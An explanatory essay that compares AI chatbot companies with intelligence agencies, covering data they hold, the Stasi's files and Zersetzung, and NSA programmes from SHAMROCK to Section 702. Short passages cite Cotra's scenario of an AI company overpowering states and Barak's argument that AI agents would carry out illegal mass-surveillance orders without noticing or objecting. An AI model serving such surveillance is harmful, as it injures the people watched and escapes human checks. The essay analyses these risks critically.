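# AI companies and intelligence agencies: what each knows about people and governments, and what limits each

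## What the claim is and how to compare a company with an intelligence agency

An intelligence agency is a state body that secretly collects and analyses information for a government's security or foreign policy. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) do this work for the United States. The Stasi did it for East Germany, mostly against the country's own people. Companies that run AI chatbots, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude), collect information for commercial reasons. A chatbot needs a question to answer, and it usually answers better with notes on the person asking. Several writers have compared the two kinds of organisation, arguing that people now type into chatbots what a spy once had to steal, intercept or buy.

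The comparison has no founding text. Privacy researchers, security writers and people who worry about the power of AI companies have each argued for a part of it, usually without the rest. In its strongest form the argument runs:

- P1: People and institutions tell AI services things that they would hide from a government or a rival.
- P2: The companies behind these services store what they receive, and can search and analyse it cheaply.
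- P3: Knowledge of this kind gives its holder power over the people and institutions it concerns.
- P4: The laws, courts and committees that restrain intelligence agencies do not bind private companies.
- Conclusion: AI companies hold the sort of knowledge that makes intelligence agencies dangerous, without the oversight that governments built to contain the danger.

P1 and P2 are largely matters of fact. The argument depends mostly on P3, where "power" could mean anything from being able to sell someone a holiday to being able to imprison them.

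### Who has argued for what

Miranda Bogen, chief technologist at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, makes the broadest argument. In Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI*, she predicted that people will voluntarily hand over "their full digital lives" to tools that promise to relieve their mental load or loneliness. She argued that a system that already has a lot of information about someone can ask for more in a way that feels natural, and that without strong privacy protections "the incentive to monetize that knowledge will be hard to resist."

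AI companies certainly have many users. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), a company announcement of 31 August, reports that ChatGPT has more than 1 billion weekly active users. Four weeks later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the number at 1.2 billion, as Rocha (2026) reported in *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas*. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, counted 950 million monthly users of the Gemini app and more than 1 billion of AI Mode, the chatbot-like version of Google Search. These totals overlap, OpenAI counts weekly users while Google counts monthly users, and none of the figures measures how many people confide private information.

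Institutions use the same services. OpenAI claimed more than two million business customers in an announcement that CTV News quoted, and Pichai said that nearly 90% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, use Google's business version of Gemini. The investor Chavez (2026), in *Big AI doesn't care about your data anymore*, argued that the real value of business prompts lies in the company's know-how. Governments are customers too, and Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* complains that the public can find out little about how these systems store and process data.

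P3 has less support. The cognitive scientist and AI critic Marcus, in *All your data belong to us*, warned of a new Big Brother and asked for comment from Carissa Véliz, a philosopher whose book title, *Privacy Is Power*, states the premise. The AI researcher Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, wrote that "private companies should not have the power of nation states", but for a different reason. In her scenario, AI speeds up AI research so much that a lead of a few months becomes an enormous gap in capability, until the police and the army depend on one company's systems for their defence. She proposes making companies sell any model they use internally and train models to obey the law rather than the company, with a third party checking both. Neither the scenario nor the remedies involve user data, so her argument would apply equally to a company that deleted every conversation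 overnight. It supports the worry about corporate power, but not the claim that this power comes from what users confide.

Foreign governments seem to think that AI companies have something worth stealing. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the chief executive of Strider, a security firm, as saying that spies target Big Tech "in the same way" as countries. But the spies may well want the models more than the chats.

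### The earlier form: surveillance capitalism

In a 2019 book, Shoshana Zuboff, a scholar at Harvard Business School, traced a business model she calls "surveillance capitalism" to Google in 2001. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, summarises it as technology companies rapidly gathering data on their users, using it to predict what those users will do, and eventually trying to change their behaviour. Zuboff called this a project of "behavioral modification" and argued that it depends on a lack of oversight. Leach treats generative AI as a continuation of the same business.

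The older companies, however, worked mainly from traces of behaviour, such as searches, clicks and purchases, and had to guess the reasons behind them, whereas a person who asks a chatbot whether to leave a marriage supplies the reasons. Axios observed that chatbots can lead people to disclose details about their health, money, work and relationships that they often do not share with search engines and social networks.

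AI also changes what a company can do with the material. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison asked ChatGPT to print its memory of him (the notes an AI service keeps about a user and draws on in later conversations). The security expert Schneier reprinted the result in *What LLMs Know About Their Users*. It included Willison's location in Half Moon Bay, California, his fondness for pelicans, his experiments with prickly pear syrup and his habit of cross-checking what he reads. It also gave his phone model, the local hour, the age of his account (237 weeks) and the number of days he had been active that month. Willison acknowledged that credit agencies, Facebook and Google may hold far more on him, but he doubted that any of them had ever sold the public a product that could turn such data into a profile a person can read.

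Schneier called this the start of "a whole new world of intimate surveillance", while granting that the profiles will sometimes be wrong. One reader of his blog tried the same request and found wrong dates, including one off by a year. The case is a single striking example, and a profile shown to its own subject is very different from one that someone else keeps. But it shows that writing such a profile now takes almost no labour.

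### What an intelligence agency does

Textbooks describe intelligence work as a cycle of five steps, though in practice they overlap and run out of order.

1. Tasking. Political leaders say what they need to know, for instance whether a neighbouring state will cut off gas supplies this winter, and the agency turns the question into a list of targets.
2. Collection. The agency gathers raw material on those targets from informants, intercepted messages, satellites, public records and data it buys. Some of this is content, which is what a message says. Some is metadata, the record of who sent it, when, from where and to whom.
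3. Processing. Staff and machines decrypt, translate, transcribe and index the material until someone can search it.
4. Analysis. Specialists weigh the pieces against one another, decide what they mean and say how confident they are.
5. Dissemination. The agency sends its report to the officials who asked for it. They may act on it, and their next questions start the cycle again.

Rules of minimisation, which limit how much personal data an agency collects, keeps, searches or passes on, can apply at any point after tasking.

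Measured against this cycle, a chatbot company looks strong in the middle stages and unusual in the first and last. Collection takes little effort because users supply the information themselves. Much of the processing is unnecessary because the text is already machine-readable, and users often state their motives. Analysis used to require people, and the Stasi needed both a large staff and a network of informants. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), an essay about AI in government hands, argues that AI removes the need for these people, and with it the risk that some of them will leak, refuse to take part or blow the whistle.

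The likeness is weakest in tasking. Ordinarily the user sets the question, and no minister asks OpenAI to find out about a named person. Dissemination also differs, because the answer goes back to the user or the company uses what it knows in other ways, such as advertising. OpenAI chooses advertisements based on the current conversation and, depending on the country and the user's settings, the user's wider activity in ChatGPT. Advertisers pay to reach users chosen this way, but they don't see the conversations, and the knowledge stays with OpenAI. The comparison therefore depends largely on whether anyone other than the user can set the questions, and on who then receives the answers.

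### What an AI company holds

Chats are only one source of the data that a large AI company may hold. The table lists the main types, although no company holds all of them for every user.

| Type of data | What it consists of |
|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | What the user types, says or shows to the system, and what the system answers |
| Uploads | Contracts, medical results, photographs, computer code |
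| Memory | Notes on the user's interests, habits, work and home |
| Connected mail, files and apps | Whatever the user lets the service open, such as an inbox, a calendar or a shared drive |
| Agent activity | The steps that an AI agent takes for the user: sites it visits, forms it fills in, purchases it makes |
| Business data | Employees' prompts, internal documents and shared projects |
| Usage metadata | Device, time of day, rough location, how often and how long the person uses the service |
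| Abuse-monitoring flags | Marks that software or staff put on conversations that may break the company's rules |

The newest products add most to the middle of the table. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, an always-on assistant that users can connect to other apps and leave working in the background, and Space, a workspace that teams share with ChatGPT (Scribner, 2026, *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference*). According to Axios, OpenAI has also announced Computer History, an optional feature that lets ChatGPT keep a record of the apps and websites a person uses. When it is on, OpenAI can learn things that users don't think to mention.

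Companies differ widely in how much of this they keep. Apple processes what it can on the user's device and sends harder requests to a system that, by Apple's account, uses the data only to answer them and keeps the content inaccessible to Apple. Meta says it may use conversations with its AI to personalise content and advertising, but that it does not personalise advertising from conversations on certain sensitive topics, including health, religion and politics. It has also begun to offer an "Incognito Chat" that stores nothing. Many services let users view and delete what the memory contains. A company's retention period, which is how long it keeps data before deleting it, therefore depends partly on engineering and partly on the user's settings.

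### Objections

Using a chatbot is voluntary, and a ChatGPT user can delete a memory or close the account, whereas the target of an intelligence agency usually does not know of the surveillance and cannot decline it. This difference is real but smaller than it looks, because consent requires some idea of what one is consenting to. Stanford's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations* (2025) presents research led by Jennifer King, who found that six leading American companies feed users' inputs back into their models and that developers' privacy documents are often unclear. Resignation can also look like consent. In a 2023 Pew poll cited by The Argument, 81% of Americans were concerned about how companies use their data and 71% about how the government does, yet 61% doubted that anything they could do would make a difference. Users also share information about people who did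 not volunteer it, such as an employee whose manager pastes a performance review into a chatbot.

A second objection is that OpenAI cannot arrest, tax or deport anyone. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* gives the example of a tax authority with an AI workforce, whose leaders could open investigations into their political enemies on a large scale. The example is frightening because a tax authority can ruin people, and the essay stresses that governments hold the monopoly on violence. A company with the same files could embarrass, manipulate or exclude someone, which is bad but a different order of harm. This objection would be close to decisive if the files always stayed with the company, but sometimes the state obtains them. Police can demand them, a company can make a referral (choose to report a user to the police), and under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance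 Act American providers must hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. In many cases, then, the company and the state need to be examined together.

An organisation can also hold data without analysing it for use against anyone. A billion conversations that nobody reads do little direct harm to the people who wrote them. Intelligence agencies have relied on this distinction. In 2013 a senator asked James Clapper, then US director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans, and Clapper said no. Defense Department rules at the time counted electronic data as "collected" only once someone had processed it into intelligible form. *What Does Privacy Mean Now*, a blog post that starts from Clapper's exchange with the senator, raises the question of whether it matters if a human or a machine reads private data.

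At an AI company, a machine has to read everything users send for the service to work. Some of that reading serves purposes other than answering. OpenAI has published figures on how many of its users have deeply personal, vulnerable conversations, as Bauschard noted in *OpenAI Just Told Us How Much They Know About All of US*, and it could not have produced them without sorting conversations by content. Counting people in distress is different from building a case against one of them, though. Checking for misuse also does not always require an archive. 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a Chinese account of OpenAI's developer conference, lists a product, Private Intelligence, that allows safety checks without stored content.

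The oversight premise, P4, also has a weakness, because it overstates how well the agencies are overseen. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* found that intelligence agencies use AI almost entirely in secret and that Britain exempts its agencies from many of the rules it makes. Companies, meanwhile, face consumer law, the courts and, in Europe, data protection authorities. The gap in oversight may be real, but measuring it requires looking at what the agencies' overseers do in practice.

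### Questions for comparing cases

The same seven questions apply to a secret police force and a chatbot company. The answers may support different conclusions, and there is no sensible way to combine them into a single score.

1. What does the organisation collect, and how willingly do people give it? Willingness runs from a confession typed at midnight, through a default setting that nobody noticed, to a microphone in the wall.
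2. What does it infer? An inference is a fact about a person that someone works out from other data, without the person having stated it. Experiments on language models bear directly on how far this can go.
3. Who may use the information, and for what? Improving a product, choosing an advertisement and opening a criminal investigation are very different uses of the same sentence.
4. What coercive power lies behind it? This covers the organisation's own power and any that it can call on or must obey.
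5. How secret is it? A company may publish its privacy policy, and even threat reports on the misuse it has found, while its internal searches remain invisible to the people they concern.
6. Who oversees it? The overseer might be a judge, a parliament, a regulator or only the company's own staff, and it matters whether the overseer can see the records and order a stop.
7. What remedy does a person have? Someone may be able to see the file, correct it, have it deleted or sue, but only after learning that it exists.

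## The East German Stasi: files on a whole population

Most intelligence agencies keep their records closed, so outsiders have to guess what the agencies know. East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, is an exception because citizens occupied its offices in the winter of 1989–90 and a law later opened its files. Historians can now follow a name through the card indexes and see what officers did with what they learned.

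The ministry was the secret police of the Socialist Unity Party (SED), which ruled East Germany, from 1950. It spied at home and abroad and could lock people up. Its remand prison in Rostock held thousands of people between 1960 and 1989, mostly for political reasons, according to *Stasi Records Agency*, a booklet from the BStU, the office that kept the files until 2021.

### Staff and informants

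By 1989 the Stasi employed about 91,000 people full time, one for every 180 of East Germany's roughly 16.4 million inhabitants. Some employees guarded politicians or checked passports at the border, so the ratio somewhat overstates how many watched the population.

Informants, whom the Stasi called unofficial collaborators, did most of the watching at close range. Deutschlandmuseum's *Exorcizing the Stasi* (1991) says there were up to twice as many informants as staff, and that East Germans could assume colleagues, acquaintances and even relatives were reporting on them. The NZ Herald gives a figure of about 180,000 informants, and many historians use an estimate of 189,000 for 1989. Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk, a historian of East Germany, argued in 2013 for a number nearer 110,000, partly because the higher count includes people who only lent the Stasi a flat for secret meetings. Staff and informants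 together made up one in 59 inhabitants if there were 189,000 informants, and one in 82 on Kowalczuk's estimate. Both estimates put the total at some 200,000 people or more, in a country with fewer inhabitants than the Netherlands has today.

In addition to the informants, Stasi staff in the post offices picked out letters, steamed them open, copied what looked useful and resealed the envelopes. Another department tapped telephones and hid microphones in homes. In Times Higher Education's *How the Stasi archive handles potentially incriminating information*, Karsten Jedlitschka, a research manager at the archive, compared the Stasi to a vacuum cleaner.

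### From a name to a file

The Stasi used two central card indexes to find information in this mass of paper, according to the Bundesarchiv (2025), Germany's federal archive, which now keeps the files.

1. An officer who wanted to know about a person began with the index called F16, which listed people under their real names. The cards stood in phonetic order, so that Schmidt and Schmitt were close together.
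2. In many cases the F16 card carried a registration number. It did not show what kind of file the number belonged to.
3. The officer took the number to a second index, F22, whose cards stood in numerical order. The F22 card showed the type of file, for instance a surveillance case or the file of an informant, but no real name.

The Stasi split the indexes this way to protect its secrets from its own staff. A clerk who saw only F16 could not tell suspects from informants, and F22 alone did not identify anyone. For cases it considered less important, the Stasi wrote the file reference directly on the F16 card.

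About 8.2 million F16 cards survive, 5.45 million of them from Berlin and the rest from the regions. One person could have several cards, so this is not a count of people. Individual departments also kept their own indexes, and the archive now holds about 11,200 indexes with 47.8 million cards in total. The written records, cards included, fill 112.5 kilometres of shelves. The German government's report to parliament, *Evaluierungsbericht zum Transformationsprozess des Stasi-Unterlagen-Archivs in das Bundesarchiv* (2026), puts the files alone at about 1.4 billion pages. That is about 85 pages for every inhabitant of East Germany.

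The pages were spread very unevenly, though, and the Stasi did not have a file on everyone. When people ask to see theirs, the first search finds nothing in about 40% of cases. An older BStU fact sheet gives 35%, and in a further 20% the archivists found only index cards. By those older figures, fewer than half of the people who thought it worth asking were found to have a substantial file. Some files may have been lost in 1989, and someone without a file can still appear in a neighbour's.

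### What the files were for

The Stasi opened files on people and groups it regarded as hostile, distrusted or simply thought worth watching. It passed some of what it learned to the SED leadership in secret reports and some to prosecutors. It used some for Zersetzung (literally "decomposition"), the covert disruption of a target's life.

An internal directive of January 1976 set out the methods of Zersetzung. Officers could spread rumours that mixed true details with invented ones, arrange for someone to fail at work, or feed suspicions within a group of friends until it broke up. The target often had no idea that the state was involved. This secrecy was part of the appeal, because East Germany wanted international recognition in the 1970s and political trials attracted attention. The writer Jürgen Fuchs, a target, called Zersetzung the "quiet form" of terror in the title of a 1994 booklet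 that the Bundesarchiv lists among its publications.

Zersetzung depended on intimate knowledge. To break up a marriage or a circle of friends, an officer had to know who already doubted whom, who drank and who was afraid of losing a job. People now tell chatbots this sort of thing, which makes Zersetzung the best historical support for the premise that such knowledge gives its holder power. But the officer also needed the means to act on it. The East German state controlled nearly every employer, university and housing office, so an officer could end someone's career by speaking privately to their employer.

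The damage was also hard to prove. When victims claim compensation for Zersetzung or a blocked career, the authorities ask the Bundesarchiv for evidence. The archive reports that these requests are far more complex than routine ones because staff often have to work through very large files.

### The limit of labour

Someone at the Stasi had to listen to what a hidden microphone picked up, decide what mattered and type a summary, and someone else had to file it. The Bundesarchiv has digitised about 20,300 Stasi sound recordings, not all of them from bugged rooms or telephones, with a total playing time of around two million minutes. One person listening for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need almost 17 years to hear them once, without writing anything down.

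The paper files are still slow to use. The archive scans about six million pages a year, and at that rate scanning the whole collection would take more than two centuries. It has also begun to use AI on the scanned F16 cards. According to the German federal government, the software read about half of the cards without error in a pilot, and staff have to correct the rest. The cards vary widely in layout, so the result is weak evidence of what AI can do with modern text.

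In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (March 2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works at OpenAI but wrote in his own name, argued that AI lets a regime do without the many people such surveillance once required. His example is East Germany, where he says one percent of the population served as informants. (The usual estimate of 189,000 gives slightly more than one percent, and Kowalczuk's gives about 0.7.) A bureaucracy of that size is expensive and its loyalty is never certain, which is why the Soviet KGB went through repeated purges. Barak fears that AI agents would carry out even an illegal order.

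Barak adds that even a well-behaved AI agent might not recognise an improper order. A human tax inspector who reads the news at home may notice that everyone on the week's list belongs to the opposition, but a language model sees one task and then stops. The Stasi had to divide its card indexes to keep its clerks from seeing the whole picture, whereas an AI agent that handles one file at a time never sees it in the first place.

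The labour part of the argument is hard to dispute. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, also describe a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of surveillance. They compared six AI systems used in six places, including American number-plate readers, British facial-recognition vans and a Chinese policing platform, and found features that enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies.

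East German history gives weaker support to the part about loyalty. Few of the Stasi's people refused orders or leaked secrets. Werner Stiller, a foreign-intelligence officer, fled to the West with documents in 1979, and two years later East Germany executed another officer, Werner Teske, who had taken files home and considered doing the same. The regime clearly feared disobedience, but its officers' consciences did not stop the bureaucracy from working for four decades. Sania and colleagues found something similar in present-day systems, where officials often fail to carry out the human checks meant to prevent abuse. So AI would remove a safeguard that was already unreliable. The loss of the labour limit is probably the greater danger, because a state that needs no informants can watch people it would never have thought worth an officer's time.

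Barak does not think this outcome is inevitable. AI can also monitor those in power, and he argues that a provider's safeguards don't need to be perfect, because mass surveillance takes so many requests that an imperfect filter can still prevent it. This seems right as long as the provider runs the filter, but the filter offers no protection against a government that runs its own model.

### How far the likeness goes

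Barak worries more about governments than about companies, though he notes that governments sometimes "launder" surveillance by buying commercially available information, which is personal data that brokers sell to anyone. His argument is therefore about what a state could do with AI, and it involves companies mainly as suppliers of data or models.

The Stasi collected information by stealth or pressure, while chatbot users volunteer it. Much of what reached the Stasi also began with people talking freely, but to a friend they didn't know was reporting on them. Chatbot users at least know that a company is on the other end, which makes the collection much easier to defend.

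The Stasi served a single party, which also controlled the courts and the press, so an East German with a complaint had nowhere to take it. AI companies compete for users, no single company holds everyone's conversations, and judges can rule against any of them. Competition helps less against legal demands, because someone who switches from one American chatbot to another remains within reach of the same American courts. But a person can still contest a court order before an independent judge, which East Germans could not do with Zersetzung, the Stasi's covert harassment of individuals.

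### The right to read the file

In its last weeks the Stasi tried to destroy its records, often by tearing them up by hand, which was slow. Citizens stopped the destruction when they took over the offices, saving most of the files and about 16,000 containers, mainly sacks, of torn paper. By January 2026 archivists had pieced together about 1.74 million sheets by hand, from only about 600 of the containers. A company can erase a database much faster. This usually benefits the people in the database, but it can also remove evidence of what the company did.

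East Germany's first freely elected parliament set up a committee under Joachim Gauck, a former pastor, to deal with the Stasi's legacy. In August 1990 the parliament passed a law on the files. The Stasi Records Act replaced this law after reunification, at the end of December 1991. Fuchs was among the first people to read their own files, on 2 January 1992.

The Act bans any use of the files except for the purposes it lists. One of these is to let people find out what the Stasi knew about them, and for this the Act waives most of the waiting periods that normally keep personal records closed for decades. Archivists search the files on applicants' behalf and black out private information about other people, but leave visible the names of those who worked for the Stasi. If a file gives only an informant's code name, the reader can ask for the real name, which the archive can now supply in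 more than 64% of cases.

By 30 June 2025 the archive had received 7,540,177 requests under the Act. Citizens made 3,484,756 of them, including repeat and follow-up applications. More than 1.5 million people have gained access to their files, according to the Bundesarchiv's *Access to Records*. Public bodies and others checking on individuals made another 3,482,926 requests, mainly to find out whether public employees had worked for the Stasi and to settle pension claims. A democratic state openly and lawfully used a secret police archive to vet its own staff, a purpose nobody had in mind when the files were made.

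East Germans had to bring down their government before they could ask to see their Stasi files, whereas European rules now let people request their data from a company that is still in business. For many East Germans, the right came late. *SED-Opferbeauftragte fordert leichteren Zugang zu Stasi-Unterlagen* (2026) reported that Evelyn Zupke, the federal commissioner for victims of the SED dictatorship, was still calling for easier access in November 2026. About a quarter of first-time applications from citizens now concern a relative who has died or disappeared.

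## American companies and the NSA: from telegrams to Section 702

Unlike East Germany's secret police, who could open a letter without asking anyone, American agencies often needed help from the private companies that carried the telegrams and later the emails the government wanted to read. For thirty years after the Second World War, telegraph companies gave that help in secret, although their lawyers had told them it was illegal. The scandal that followed led to much of the oversight American intelligence agencies work under today.

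### Project SHAMROCK

During World War II, military censors inside the telegraph companies screened all international telegrams and passed those of foreign targets to military intelligence. The Army wanted to keep this source after the war, so in August 1945 its officers asked RCA Global, ITT World Communications and Western Union International for access to foreign governments' messages. The companies agreed against their lawyers' advice, provided that the attorney general protected them from lawsuits and that the government tried to make the arrangement legal.

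A Senate committee chaired by Frank Church uncovered the programme, Project SHAMROCK, in 1975. The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* describes it as the largest government interception programme affecting Americans. The NSA inherited SHAMROCK when President Truman created the agency in 1952, and it received copies of millions of telegrams. In the programme's later years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. RCA and ITT supplied nearly all their international traffic, while Western Union supplied only the messages of certain foreign targets and those sent to one country.

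The companies stayed nervous. In 1947 James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, told them the work was "in the highest interests of national security" and that they would not face prosecution while the current administration lasted. He warned that he could not bind his successors. The next year he quietly tried to get Congress to change the communications law, but the amendment died in committee because the Defense Department did not want senators to discuss it openly. His successor repeated the assurances in 1949. The companies apparently never asked for them again, though the programme ran for another 26 years.

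At first, the amount of labour that surveillance required protected most customers, as it did many East Germans. Clerks sorted paper tapes by hand, looking for codes in the heading that marked a foreign target's telegram, and could not sort by content. In the early 1960s RCA and ITT began storing telegrams on magnetic tape, which let the NSA search by computer, even for a name mentioned in the text. *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, Snider's memoir of investigating the NSA for the committee, describes a courier who took the train to New York every day and brought the previous day's telegrams back to the agency's headquarters in Maryland.

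Nobody told the companies that the NSA had begun to pick out Americans' messages. The Church Committee (1975) found no evidence that they asked or took any steps to prevent it. Louis Tordella, a former NSA deputy director, defended them to Snider as patriots who "never got a nickel" for their help. Snider wanted to keep the companies' names out of the report, because exposure would embarrass them and might deter others from cooperating. The committee's chief counsel, Frederick Schwarz, replied that the companies had a duty to protect their customers' privacy.

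Schwarz had the better argument. A company that hands over nearly everyone's messages cannot let the recipient decide what happens to them. The magnetic tapes also show how a limited arrangement can grow without a new agreement. The companies handed over much the same telegrams as before, but the NSA could now learn far more from them. Companies that hold old chat records face a similar problem as AI makes those records easier to search.

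### Watch lists, opened letters and COINTELPRO

From the early 1960s, other agencies gave the NSA lists of Americans whose international messages they wanted to see. At first the lists covered people travelling to Cuba and possible threats to the president. In 1967 the agencies added civil rights and antiwar activists, supposedly to find out whether foreigners were influencing them. The NSA gave the programme the code name MINARET in 1969 and told its staff to keep the agency's name off the reports. By 1973 the watch list included 600 US citizens.

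A separate drug list had 450 Americans on it. The federal narcotics bureau had wanted to listen to drug deals made from public telephones in New York, but concluded that it could not legally tap the phones. It turned to the NSA, which monitored international lines instead, and this gave the NSA access to calls from cities across the country. The NSA sent out about 1,900 reports based on the drug list.

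In October 1973, Attorney General Elliot Richardson questioned the legality of the watch lists. NSA director Lew Allen answered that the agency had collected the messages of Americans on the lists as "an incidental and unintended act" while intercepting foreign communications. But NSA staff had been using those Americans' names to select messages. The word "incidental" is now central to the dispute over Section 702.

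The CIA and the FBI ran their own programmes. According to the Church Committee (1976), the CIA opened and photographed nearly 250,000 letters between 1953 and 1973 and used them to build a computer index of almost 1.5 million names. It also indexed some 300,000 people in another computer system and kept files on about 7,200 Americans. The FBI opened at least 130,000 letters between 1940 and 1966.

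The FBI's COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", used information to damage people. Between 1956 and 1971 the bureau approved more than 2,300 actions against communists, civil rights groups, the Ku Klux Klan and others. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages and contacted employers to get people fired. The Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) calls the name a misnomer for domestic covert action.

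These methods closely resemble the Stasi's Zersetzung, and independent courts and a free press did not prevent the FBI from using them. The FBI closed COINTELPRO only after activists burgled one of its offices in 1971 and sent the stolen files to newspapers. Still, the exposure led to a public inquiry and new laws without a change of regime.

### The oversight built afterwards

When Snider began work in 1975, one staff member on each of two Senate committees had clearance to see NSA material, and both dealt mainly with the agency's budget. No statute defined what the NSA could do. Its general counsel maintained that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and normally requires police to get a warrant, did not apply when the agency intercepted Americans' international messages for foreign intelligence. Snider found SHAMROCK only because the CIA's list of its own possible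 abuses mentioned an office in New York for copying telegrams.

Over the following years Congress and successive presidents built several layers of control.

| Check | What it can do | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Senate and House intelligence committees (1976 and 1977) | See secret programmes, question officials, influence budgets, write laws | They cannot order an agency to end an operation, and members can rarely tell the public what they know |
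| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, FISA (1978) | Makes the government show a judge probable cause that a target is a foreign power or its agent | It leaves much collection abroad to other rules |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, FISC (1978) | Approves, refuses or limits surveillance, and demands explanations of errors | It usually hears only the government and relies heavily on the government's own reports |
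| Executive Order 12333 (1981) | Sets rules for intelligence work, including collection abroad that FISA does not cover | It requires no court approval, and a president can rewrite it |
| Inspectors general | Read internal records, audit an agency and report to Congress | They can recommend changes but not impose them |
| Minimisation rules | Limit how long agencies keep Americans' information and who sees it | They make exceptions, for instance when a name is needed to understand foreign intelligence |

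The intelligence committees know far more than their predecessors did, but secrecy limits what they can do with the knowledge. In 2013, Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate committee, questioned James Clapper about NSA data collection. Wyden knew that Clapper's denial was wrong but could not say so in public. Inspectors general are vulnerable because a president can dismiss them. Donald Trump removed more than a dozen in January 2025.

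The FISC consists of eleven federal judges chosen by the chief justice, and it sometimes rejects government applications. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, describes an application to collect intelligence on the drug trade that the court rejected in February 2025 because the judges wanted stricter rules on Americans' information. They approved a revised version in April. The court can appoint outside experts to argue for privacy, but these experts cannot appeal, so the case normally ends if the government wins.

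In an intelligence report about a foreign suspect's emails, minimisation means that the analyst replaces an American correspondent's name with a phrase such as "a U.S. person". A reader at another agency can ask for the name if their work requires it. The NSA revealed 24,487 identities in response to such requests in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before. ODNI attributes the increase to a single report on foreign hackers trying to break into American infrastructure. The names in that report may well have been those of potential victims.

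### How a Section 702 order reaches a company

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration again collected international communications without going to the FISC. The programme became public in 2005, and the government then asked the court to approve it. In 2007 the court insisted on judging each target separately. Officials complained that this took too much work and left gaps in their intelligence. Congress responded by passing a temporary law that year and Section 702 in July 2008.

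Under Section 702 the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the FISC a certification, normally once a year. It sets out the kinds of intelligence they want and the rules for choosing targets, minimising data and searching it. The court has approved certifications on foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since 2025, drugs. The judges assess the rules and the agencies' record of following them, but they do not approve individual targets.

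An NSA analyst chooses a target and records why that person is probably a foreigner outside the United States who is likely to have or exchange relevant intelligence. The analyst then selects an email address, phone number or other identifier that the target uses. Justice Department lawyers review these choices afterwards.

A company that receives a directive, a legal order to assist, must hand over the communications of the selected accounts. Under PRISM, a programme that former NSA contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013, the NSA obtained data this way from internet companies including Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. Under a separate programme, it took messages from the cables that carry internet traffic.

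A company can challenge a directive before the FISC, but if it loses and still refuses, the court can hold it in contempt. Yahoo resisted an order under the temporary law and lost in 2008. The proceedings were secret, so its customers did not know about the challenge. Yahoo could still take its case to a judge, whereas the telegraph companies had relied on private promises from cabinet secretaries. PRISM also differs from SHAMROCK in that companies hand over data on selected accounts instead of nearly all their traffic.

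Many accounts are selected, though. ODNI estimates that the government had 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, 20% more than in 2024. It had 606 targets, 49 of them Americans, under the parts of FISA that require individual court orders. There were therefore nearly 600 times as many targets under Section 702, and a judge did not have to approve any of them individually.

### Searching for Americans

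The government may not use Section 702 to target American citizens, permanent residents or American companies. But if a student in Ohio writes to an uncle in Karachi who is a target, the NSA gets those messages too. This is called incidental collection, but it is not necessarily rare, and the agencies do not necessarily delete what they get. Nobody has published a count of the Americans affected.

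Agencies can then search, or "query", the stored messages using an American's name, email address or telephone number. With few exceptions, the person searching must have a specific reason to expect foreign intelligence in the results. Each agency can search only the Section 702 data it holds. The FBI receives data on about 3% of targets, those relevant to its full national security investigations.

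FBI staff made more than 278,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2022, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an encyclopedia article. They searched for Black Lives Matter protesters, people involved in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, donors to a congressional campaign, journalists, members of Congress and crime victims. The FISC called the violations "persistent and widespread" but did not end the programme.

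The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024 renewed Section 702 for two years and tightened the rules. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that FBI staff now need a supervisor's or lawyer's approval before searching Section 702 data for an American, except in emergencies. They must also record their reasons. Searches for politicians or journalists generally need the deputy director's approval. The FBI can no longer search solely for evidence of a crime, with narrow exceptions. The law also bans the NSA from collecting messages that merely mention a target.

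FBI searches for Americans fell steeply, from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The FBI counts search terms, and one person can account for several. More than half of the fall came before the 2024 law, after the FBI had begun to tighten its procedures. Elizabeth Goitein (2026) of the Brennan Center for Justice, a critic of the programme, warned in testimony to Congress that the FBI had failed to track all its searches and that the true number might be much higher. The number of search terms for Americans that the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center used to look at message contents roughly doubled, from 3,755 in 2023 to 7,724 in 2025.

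This record supports both the defenders and the critics of American oversight. Reviewers found the violations, the court described them and Congress changed the law, none of which would have happened under SHAMROCK. But reviewers caught most of the misuse only after the searches, and the people affected generally didn't know about them and so could not complain. This kind of oversight seems better at correcting bad practices over several years than at protecting individuals at the time of a search.

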